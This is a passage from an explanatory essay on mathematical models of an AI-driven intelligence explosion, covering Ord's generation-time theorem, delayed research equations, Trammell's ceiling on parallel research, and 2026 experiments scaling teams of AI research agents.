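Many projects involve both kinds of lag. For example, a chemical company builds a pilot plant and then runs it to learn whether a process works. Pakes and Schankerman's figures combine the two lags. An AI company can start a second training run before the first has finished, but then it cannot use the first run's results to plan the second.

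*GATE* applies steep adjustment costs to building chips, but research spending improves software immediately. Research has diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.14, so doubling the budget raises the growth rate of software efficiency by only 10%. A planner who spends enough can still get any number of research results in a year, even if each one depends on the last.

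## Toby Ord's model of the time round the feedback loop

A larger budget cannot produce more research results per year if each result depends on the one before. Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford University, applies a similar constraint to AI that improves AI. In his model, researchers find an improvement, build it into an AI system and put that system to work on research, then repeat the loop. The central quantity is the generation time, which is the time taken to go round the loop once. Ord's main result is that progress cannot reach a singularity unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

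### Continuous growth and growth in steps

In the standard models, every improvement speeds up research the moment somebody makes it. That is how they can reach infinity at a finite date. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gives a compact example:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

If x starts at 1, the solution is (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite (a singularity) when t reaches n. With n = 1, the rate of progress is the square of the current level. If t is in years, capability reaches 2 after six months, 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 years and infinity after one year. A smaller exponent only postpones the singularity. With an exponent of 1.1, n is 10 and the singularity comes after ten years.

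Now suppose capability changes only at the end of each trip round the loop. Each trip adds x² times the length of the trip, so the starting pace is the same as before.

| Years | No loop | A trip takes 0.1 years | A trip takes one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 6.1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | no value | 16,000 | 2 |

If each trip round the loop takes one year, capability goes on to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after five years. This growth is extremely fast, but capability is finite on every date because only a finite number of trips finish by then, and each adds a finite amount. Bigger improvements do not change this. Ord considers a loop that adds e^A each time, where A is capability. Capability then grows as a tower of exponentials but still never reaches infinity.

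The doubling time is therefore the wrong measure to watch for signs of a singularity. In the example with one-year trips, capability doubles in the first year, triples in the second and grows sevenfold in the third. Its average doubling time falls from 12 months to under eight and then to just over four, and keeps falling towards zero, even though the generation time stays at one year.

Growth of this kind, faster than exponential but without a singularity, hardly appears in the usual equations. Let f(A) be the rate of progress at level A. Climbing a small step dA takes dA/f(A), so the time to climb from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity is

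t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

with the integral running from A₀ upwards without end. If it comes to a finite number, there is a singularity at that time. For f(A) = A² and a start at 1, the integral is 1. For f(A) = A it is infinite, and growth is exponential. When f is a power of A, as in most economic models, anything faster than exponential has a singularity.

Other functions fall in between. For f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite, but the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Ord suggests that this might happen if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Such cases occupy a narrow range between two much larger ones in continuous equations, but in a loop of fixed length, all faster-than-exponential growth is of this kind.

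### The two conditions for a singularity

Ord's theorem covers loops whose length can change. Let T₁ be the duration of the first trip, T₂ of the second, and so on. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- capability grows beyond every limit as the number of trips increases.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of trips round the loop can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on that date. If capability has an upper limit, even infinitely many trips can't raise it above that limit. If the generation times have a finite total and capability has no upper limit, infinitely many trips finish before the date given by that total, and capability passes every finite level before then.

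The time per trip can shrink towards zero without allowing infinitely many trips in a finite time. If the first trip takes a month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month, and so on, the total time grows slowly but without limit, so only a finite number of trips fit before any date. More than 12,000 fit into the first ten months.

Exceeding one condition by any amount does not make up for failing the other. Ord describes a loop whose generation times shrink as 1/n and which multiplies A by 2^A on each trip. This loop has no singularity, but a loop whose times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, does have one, even though its nth trip adds only 1/n.

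Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 in both loops and the first trip takes a month. The loop without a singularity completes four trips in just over two months, and its A is then a number with 620 digits, while the other loop's is about 3. The second loop reaches its singularity after about 101 months, and halfway there its A is only around 70. Whether a model has a singularity can therefore be a very poor guide to how fast it grows over any period that matters.

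### Solomonoff's chips with a minimum time

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gives an early example of a shrinking generation time. Suppose computer chips double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the work of designing them. The next chips run the AI researchers twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year and the fourth a quarter. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

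Moravec noticed that the total time can be finite even if the speedup is not exponential. If the nth generation of chips is n² times as fast as the first, the doublings take 2 years, 6 months, about 2.7 months and so on, adding up to 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total is infinite.

In practice, a factory needs some time to make new chips, however fast the designers think. The table shows how Solomonoff's example changes when each doubling must take at least a certain time.

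| Shortest possible doubling | Chip speed after 4 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | no value | no value |
| 1 month | 64 times | 260,000 times | 3 × 10²³ times |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times | 540 million times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 16 times | 512 times |

With a three-month minimum, the first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, as before. Every later doubling also takes three months, so growth settles at 16-fold a year. If every doubling had taken two years, like the first, ten years would have brought only a 32-fold increase.

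Ord lists other obstacles that the example leaves out. Sustaining chip progress has needed more and more researchers and money, and physics limits how far it can go. These obstacles affect how much each trip round the loop achieves or how much work it takes, but each trip would still have a minimum time without them.

### Loops from seconds to decades

Since some loops take seconds and others decades, the minimum time depends on which loop drives progress. The fastest loops change very little of the system. An AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but the model itself stays the same, and Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly. If daily rewrites raised performance by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. Further progress would then require a slower loop, such as training a new model.

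A slow loop may contain many experiments. Suppose a new generation of AI needs ten four-week experiments in sequence, as in the ten-round project from the earlier sections, followed by a 13-week training run. Even if thinking took no time, one trip round the loop would take at least 53 weeks. If AI chose the experiments so well that two were enough, the minimum would fall to 21 weeks.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and he sketches how an intelligence explosion might go with that limit. At first, human researchers set the pace and progress is exponential. As AI takes over their work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Finally, AI approaches an upper limit on its abilities and progress levels off.

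For example, suppose the first trip takes six months, each one is 10% shorter than the last, and none can take less than a month. Growth then accelerates for 17 trips, or 50 months. If each trip doubles capability, growth rises from fourfold a year to about 4,000-fold a year. If each trip improves capability by only 10%, growth rises from 21% a year to about threefold a year. Growth returns to exponential only if each trip continues to bring the same proportional gain, which Ord finds plausible but does not derive from evidence.

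### Measuring the generation time

Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This would be useful, but the reports would have to distinguish generation time from the interval between releases, which measures throughput. A company that starts a new three-month training run every month can release 12 models a year. A lesson learned from studying one finished model still takes at least three months to reach another finished model, so the generation time is at least three months.

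No finite stretch of data on capability can prove or rule out a singularity, because Ord's two conditions concern every future trip round the loop. Growth can speed up every month without leading to one. Suppose an AI system's capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, capability is about 300 times higher after a year, but it never becomes infinite. Evidence on how far companies could shorten the loop would be more informative.

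The choice of measure also matters, because some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, even though its success rate has only risen to 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the AI could still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Replacing a measure by its logarithm, however, makes no difference to whether there is a singularity, because if one grows without limit, so does the other.

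### A fixed delay in the research equation

In the delayed equation from the first section, Li and colleagues make the AI workforce depend on the quality of AI software D months ago:

dA/dt = c A(t)^(1−β) (k A(t−D))^λ

Any fixed delay D removes the singularity, which can be proved by considering one period of length D at a time. If D is three months, the workforce during the first three months depends on software from before the start. That software is finite, so progress over those months is finite. The workforce in the next three months depends on software from the first three, which is also finite, and the same reasoning applies to every later period. The singularity also disappears in a version of the model where improvements arrive at random times.

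To find how fast software does grow, Li and colleagues set B = A^β. The equation then becomes

dB/dt = C B(t−D)^r

where C = βck^λ. Once B is large, each period of length D raises it to roughly the power r, which multiplies its logarithm by r. The logarithm of A grows in the same way, so in the long run

log log A ≈ t × log(r) / D

With r = 1.386, log A eventually doubles every 6.4 months if D is three months, and every 25 months if D is a year. If software has become a thousand times better, the next doubling of log A makes it a million times better than at the start, and the one after that makes it a trillion times better.

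The table shows the early years, which the long-run formula does not describe well. It uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and progress starts at a pace that would double software quality every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. Li and colleagues use the same starting conditions, in which no earlier improvements are waiting to take effect.

| Months | No delay | D = 3 months | D = 12 months | Constant pace |
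|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 26 times | 4.8 times | 2.8 times | 6.3 times |
| 17 | infinite | 11 times | 4 times | 14 times |
| 24 | no value | 52 times | 7.5 times | 40 times |
| 36 | no value | 4,800 times | 23 times | 256 times |

(Without a delay the singularity comes at 16.7 months, instead of the 19 in the first section, because growth already accelerates during the first doubling, which takes only 3.9 months.)

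A three-month delay removes the singularity but still allows a very fast takeoff. After three years, software quality is doubling in about 1.3 months, and the doubling time is still falling. A 12-month delay matters much more, as software then takes roughly eight years to catch up with the constant pace. In both cases, the workforce does not grow until the delay has passed, while ideas get harder to find, so progress slows before it speeds up. A company that already had many improvements in development would start faster.

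*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* supports the long-run formula. Its model has a reproduction number, R, which measures the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research relative to how fast research gets harder. If both are constant, R equals r and the model reduces to the delayed equation. As research throughput rises, the rate at which an improvement's effects can multiply approaches ln(R) divided by the delay. With R = 2 and a delay of half a year, the effects can double at most once every six months, no matter how many experiments the company runs.

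Li and colleagues point out that their proof requires the whole AI workforce to wait for D. If even a small part of the workforce benefits from improvements immediately, and can keep doing so without limit, the model again produces a singularity. Better prompts or tools might provide such immediate benefits for a while. Strictly, no benefit is instantaneous, so Ord's theorem still rules out a singularity, but a generation time of a few seconds would hardly slow progress.

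### A fixed month for every doubling

Li and colleagues took their values from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper on the evidence for such an explosion and on policies to deal with it. It lists four frictions that could slow the feedback:

- diminishing returns to research effort
- limited compute for experiments and limited data for training
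- tasks that are hard to automate
- processes that take a long time, above all training runs.

The paper has estimates or models for the first three frictions but no direct evidence on how much the fourth would slow progress. Its calculation of the speed of an explosion includes only diminishing returns. That calculation produces the shrinking doublings described in the first section. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recently observed, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's progress at the present pace takes about five weeks.

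In the last column of the table, one of the 4.5 months observed per doubling is fixed, to allow for an experiment or a short training run that nobody can speed up, and the other 3.5 can shrink. Adding an extra fixed month to every doubling would be a simple way to include waiting, but the observed 4.5 months must already include some.

| Doublings | Improvement | Months, no fixed wait | Months, one month added | Months, one of the 4.5 fixed |
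|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 32 times | 14.0 | 19.0 | 15.9 |
| 9 | 512 times | 17.2 | 26.2 | 22.3 |
| 20 | 1 million times | 18.7 | 38.7 | 34.5 |
| 30 | 1 billion times | 18.7 | 48.7 | 44.6 |

Over nine doublings, the fixed month delays the result by five to nine months. It affects the pace of progress more, because no doubling can take less than a month. Progress can therefore never be more than 4.5 times as fast as today, so the tenfold acceleration never happens. The growth rate levels off at 12 doublings, or about 4,000-fold, a year.

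Li and colleagues' three-month delay is longer than this one-month wait, yet their equation allows doublings to become arbitrarily short. This is because the delay applies to a whole generation of AI, which can bring any number of doublings. While a new model is in training, the existing AI researchers keep finding improvements, and the equation includes no wait for their experiments. If they could find a hundred improvements without testing one before starting the next, a single training run could include them all. If each improvement needs the result of the last, a fixed wait for each doubling is more accurate. The long-run pace therefore depends on how many research steps within one generation must be done one after another, which none of these equations includes.

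### What a λ of 1.40 means

When the parallelization exponent, λ, is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord assumes λ is at most 1, and most of the estimates described earlier are well below 1.

The figure of 1.40 comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which averaged over three fields of AI research and measured research effort by the volume of publications. A footnote in the paper describes exponents above 1 as unrealistic. The data contain only an average rate of progress for each field, which is not enough to estimate λ and β separately. The hope is that their ratio, r, is more reliable.

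However, Chan and colleagues' timescale also depends on the difference λ − β, because each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If both exponents shrink in proportion, their ratio stays the same but the difference changes. The next table keeps r at 1.386 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months until progress is ten times as fast |
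|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 87% | 32 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 94% | 72 |

The last row uses the exponent Davidson and Houlden applied to labour. It gives six years instead of a year and a half, even with no fixed wait. The singularity exists in every row because its existence depends only on r, as does the long-run speed of the delayed equation. An r above 1 is therefore weak evidence for rapid acceleration unless λ is also known.

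Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software quality. They note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, so more capable AI could add more to research than their assumption implies. This would have the same effect in the equation as a larger λ, so it is a possible reason for a high exponent. But publication counts do not measure this effect, so it cannot justify the figure of 1.40 in particular.

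### Fast growth without a singularity

A finite generation time does not make AI progress slow enough to manage. Ord points out that if AI made everything happen ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, which could already be dangerous.

A change in AI capability can even take less time than the delay. In the fastest scenario in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, improvements take half a year to start helping research, but the simulated AI goes from a threshold for general intelligence to one for superintelligence in 0.45 years, compared with 72 years without the feedback. The thresholds and the strength of the feedback are illustrative choices, not estimates. The mechanism does not depend on them. A fixed delay postpones the effect of every improvement by the same amount, so many improvements made close together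 also take effect close together.

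## Phil Trammell's model of a ceiling on parallel research

A model can also stay finite if only a limited number of researchers can be useful at one time. Ord notes that an intelligence explosion might run into a limit on how quickly capability can rise, in absolute or percentage terms. This limit would be separate from the minimum generation time. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, has a model of how such a limit could arise.

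Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from a difference between making goods and making discoveries. A firm that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by duplicating what it already does. A research team that duplicates another team's work produces only a second copy of the same blueprint, which is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

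Trammell's example is a robot factory whose engineers are trying to lower production costs. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. But a model with a constant exponent of 3/4 on research effort implies that two million times as many engineers could do in ten minutes what normally takes a year.

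Better tools can raise the number of engineers who can usefully work at once. For example, an accurate enough simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at the same time. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and counts Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents among them.

### Three ways the ceiling can rise

In Trammell's model, effective research is the smaller of two quantities: the raw research inputs, S, and the amount that current parallelization technology can put to use, P. A simple version, with λ set to 1, is

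dB/dt = ½ × min(S, P)

The table shows the level of technology, B, in each of Trammell's three cases, with time in years. B is on the same scale as in Li and colleagues' delayed equation, where each further unit takes the same amount of effective research. Once AI does all the research, better software enlarges the AI workforce, so S equals B^r, where r is the returns to research. The table uses r = 2, and S and P both start at 1.

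| Years after full automation | Ceiling keeps up with the workforce (P = B²) | Ceiling rises more slowly (P = B^1.5) | Ceiling rises only as fast as technology (P = B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 1.9 | 20 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | infinite | 4 | 2.7 |
| 3 | no value | 16 | 4.5 |
| 4 | no value | infinite | 7.4 |

In the first case, the ceiling makes no difference, and the standard result holds. In the second, the explosion still happens but takes twice as long. In the third, growth stays at 65% a year, which is the kind of percentage limit that Ord mentions. If the ceiling never rose, technology would gain half a unit a year and reach only 3 after four years.

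More generally, if P grows as B^m, a singularity requires both r and m to exceed 1. An estimate of r below 1 therefore still rules out an explosion driven by software alone, but an estimate above 1 is no longer enough to show that one would occur.

The table assumes that the workforce is already at the ceiling when full automation arrives. Trammell thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually been the tighter limit, so the workforce may start below the ceiling. If the ceiling starts at ten times the size of the workforce, the singularity in the second case comes only about a week later than it would with no ceiling. With the same ceiling, growth in the third case accelerates for 1.8 years and settles at ten times its initial rate, which means technology improves about 150-fold a year. A ceiling that eventually prevents a singularity may therefore do little to slow the first years of a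 takeoff.

### Why past growth does not reveal the ceiling

If there have always been fewer researchers than could be put to use, past data show how progress responds to more researchers. But the data give only a lower limit for the ceiling, and almost no information about how fast it has been rising.

For example, imagine two fields in which research effort has grown 20% a year for ten years. Both ceilings started at twice the research effort, but the first has risen by 20% a year and the second by 50%. The two fields have made the same progress, because neither has reached its ceiling. Now AI makes research effort grow fivefold a year, the rate in the conservative scenario of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, while each ceiling keeps rising at its old pace. After five years, research effort is 3,125 times what it was just before AI sped up its growth. The first field can use only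 about five times that earlier effort, and the second about 140 times.

This is a problem for the usual evidence about an intelligence explosion. Forethought, for instance, argued from past data that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Trammell considers such evidence informative but incomplete, and he still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. His objection applies most strongly to forecasts of its timing and speed.

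The assumption that ceilings keep rising at their old pace may be too pessimistic, since AI researchers could also work on better ways to coordinate. Trammell answers that raising the ceiling is itself a research problem, and that this research has a ceiling too.

### Computations that have to wait

According to Trammell, this ceiling has two sources in AI research. The first is serial depth within experiments. For example, the steps of a training run must happen in order, so extra chips cannot make later steps start early. Finishing the steps sooner requires a technological advance, such as faster chips.

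A company also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models with 10 trillion parameters. Trammell calculates that storing them all with today's technology would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

Computer scientists have a theory of which computations can be divided. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, several people could fill in different squares at once. In a hard one, each square depends on others, so extra people don't help. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but more processors speed up only the easy ones.

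Their formal definition uses circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations arranged in layers. Operations within a layer happen at the same time, so a circuit's width represents parallel work and its depth represents the number of sequential steps. A problem counts as parallel if, as its size N grows, some circuit can solve it with a width no greater than a fixed power of N and a depth no greater than a fixed power of log N, and as inherently serial otherwise.

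Adding a million numbers is a parallel problem. With enough processors, a computer can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish after 20 rounds. Rule 110 seems to be different. It is a set of eight simple rules that turn one row of black and white cells into the next. To find the colour of a cell in the millionth row, a computer apparently has to work out the rows in order. (No one has proved this. It depends on the widely held belief that some problems a computer can solve reasonably quickly are inherently serial.)

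More processors can sometimes replace steps, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of steps replaced. A computer could guess an entire chain of results and check all the steps at once. If each step has two equally likely outcomes, a guess at a 20-step chain is right about once in a million tries. A 100-step chain would need around 10³⁰ tries.

Liu and colleagues also cite practical evidence. In one robot-control task, a neural network with twice as many layers did better than one with layers 16 times as wide. On mathematics problems, longer chains of reasoning did better than a majority vote among several attempts that used the same total amount of text.

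The theory supports a minimum number of steps, but it does not show that AI experiments are close to that minimum. Liu and colleagues point out that the theory concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and that it may be possible to compute an approximate answer in parallel even where an exact one cannot be. An AI researcher rarely needs the exact model that a particular training run would produce, so a smaller or shorter run can sometimes replace it. The theory also counts steps, not hours, so a faster chip shortens the wait without changing the number of steps that must run in sequence.

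### Coordinating many copies of an AI

The second source of the ceiling is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide the promising directions among themselves without overlapping, learn from one another's results and combine what they find.

Copies of an AI system have large advantages over people here, because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore thinks the number of researchers who can work together could make a one-time jump. In the earlier example, a tenfold jump made growth in the third case ten times as fast. But if the workforce keeps growing, a one-time jump only delays the point at which the ceiling starts to matter.

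Being alike also has a drawback, because copies of the same system tend to share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. In *Athanor* (2026), four AI agents spent 104 hours turning a raw language model into one that slightly outscored its maker's finished version. The agents combined known methods and settled early on a single recipe. Trammell thinks further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

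AI could also speed up research in ways that do not depend on the number of researchers. AI systems could have better research taste, and they could think faster without needing more coordination. They would also presumably not leave to found competing companies, and such departures seriously slow innovation in some growth models. None of this shortens an experiment, but it means that a low ceiling on the number of researchers would not by itself prevent fast progress. Trammell's model is a stronger objection to forecasts that rely on a growing AI population than to those, like the AI Futures Project's, that rely mostly on research taste.

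### More agents in a fixed time

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time. One candidate problem is NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. The fixed period matters because progress in a long project can slow either because too many researchers are working at once or because easy ideas are running out. Comparing groups of different sizes over the same period helps separate these two causes.

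Several teams ran similar experiments in 2026, though none was designed to estimate Trammell's ceiling. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran one, four or eight agents on 30 machine-learning competitions, giving each agent its own chip. The table shows the average percentage of human competitors the agents outperformed.

| Agents | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
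| 1 | 41 | 57 | 64 |
| 4 | 57 | 71 | 77 |
| 8 | 60 | 72 | 76 |

Eight agents did slightly better in three hours than one agent did in 24, with the same total chip time. Up to eight agents, the work could be divided with almost no loss. But eight agents were hardly better than four, and the differences between them are well within the margin of error.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to their results, in which the score is 100g/(g + 1) and

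g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

N is the number of agents, t is the time in hours, and the logarithms are to base 10. The formula fits well within the range they tested. But they chose a form in which the score approaches 100 with either unlimited time or unlimited agents, so it cannot reveal a ceiling on what adding agents can achieve. According to the formula, about 670,000 agents could achieve in one hour what eight achieve in 72. But the agents could run programs for up to nine hours each, and a solution that needs a run that long can't be ready in one hour.

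A larger test found that too many agents can make the result worse. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave up to 100 agents 12 hours on tasks such as speeding up code for AI chips and writing formal proofs. An automatic scorer rated every attempt. On the four tasks where they tried one big team, the team's score rose at first as it grew but fell between 64 and 100 agents, whereas in Trammell's formula agents above the ceiling have no effect.

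The fall is weak evidence for a general limit near 64. Wang and colleagues ran each large team size only one to five times. In the largest teams, the shared forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, so a better forum might have moved the peak.

Adding agents that worked alone never made the result worse, because the scorer kept the best attempt, but the gains shrank quickly. Fifty agents achieved 81 to 100% of the improvement that 100 did. Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which scores follow a normal distribution. The expected best of N attempts then exceeds the average by roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations. The exact figures are 1.5 for ten attempts, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. This gap has no upper limit, but it grows more slowly than any positive power of N.

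One result from Wang and colleagues suggests that calendar time was not the main constraint on at least one task, which was to classify the points in a network. A single agent's average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents who shared their findings for six hours, at the same total cost as the 12-hour session, gained about five points more. Wang and colleagues varied session length only for this task, and a task that needs a single ten-hour training run would give a different result.

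Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, interprets the evidence as showing that extra agents help more with speed than with harder problems, but acknowledges that the data are limited. Naam reports that OpenAI's use of AI text per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Treating that text as research effort would imply an exponent of about 0.1, but a shortage of chips for experiments could produce the same figures. An introduction to the article mentions a possible counterexample, which is that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. However, mathematical research involves little waiting for experiments.

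### Raising the number of useful agents

Trammell's three cases depend more on how the ceiling moves as tools improve than on where it is now. The same experiments show that organisation can make a large difference even when the underlying AI doesn't change.

- **Sharing results.** Eight of Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agents, working without any shared record, outperformed 65% of human competitors after 72 hours, about the same as a single agent. With a shared pool of solutions to build on, eight agents reached 76%.
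- **Splitting a large team.** Wang and colleagues' ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30% on all four tasks. The scorer then picked the best team's result, which would be harder in research without a clear score.
- **Removing the manager.** In three tasks, teams in which one agent assigned all the work did worse than teams with a shared forum, and worse than agents working alone. The workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it.

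Starting afresh can help too. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, 2026) found that agents make smaller and smaller changes as their records of past attempts grow. They had a team of four agents periodically discard everything except its best solution. On a programming contest, a team that had stopped improving gained 9.2% after doing this, compared with 1.4% if it carried on as before. A single agent that started afresh gained 4.5%, so better teamwork explains only part of the benefit.

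One of Tan and colleagues' tasks, improving a program that trains a small language model in five minutes, is close to the test Trammell suggested. Four separate agents did no better than one with the same total budget, but they may have saved time, because they split the budget and could work simultaneously. If the single agent needed its whole budget to reach its result, the four matched it in perhaps a quarter of the time. If it had stopped improving early on, they saved little or no time.

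Physical experiments can also benefit from parallel work if there is enough equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each AI agent tested ways of training its own robot and copied successful methods from other agents. Adding more pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable method, because more tests could run at once and each agent could build on the others' tests.

All these experiments used tasks that fit into hours or days, and the largest involved 100 agents. They show that better organisation can raise the ceiling, but they do not measure whether the ceiling would rise faster than technology over many generations of AI. That determines whether the result is an explosion or steady growth.

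Trammell's underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests studying the improvements people have already made to a program such as NanoGPT. If each improvement works equally well without the others, researchers could have found them all at the same time. If some work only in combination, researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

*AutoScientists* (2026) provides a small set of improvements that would suit such a study. Three teams of agents worked in parallel on different parts of a language model's training program and made seven accepted changes in 93 experiments, while a single agent made none in 100. One change only remeasured the starting point. The other six include a different order of operations inside the model, a new way of setting its initial values and a different final learning rate. Testing each of these six alone and in combination would show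 how many could have come from a single round of parallel experiments.
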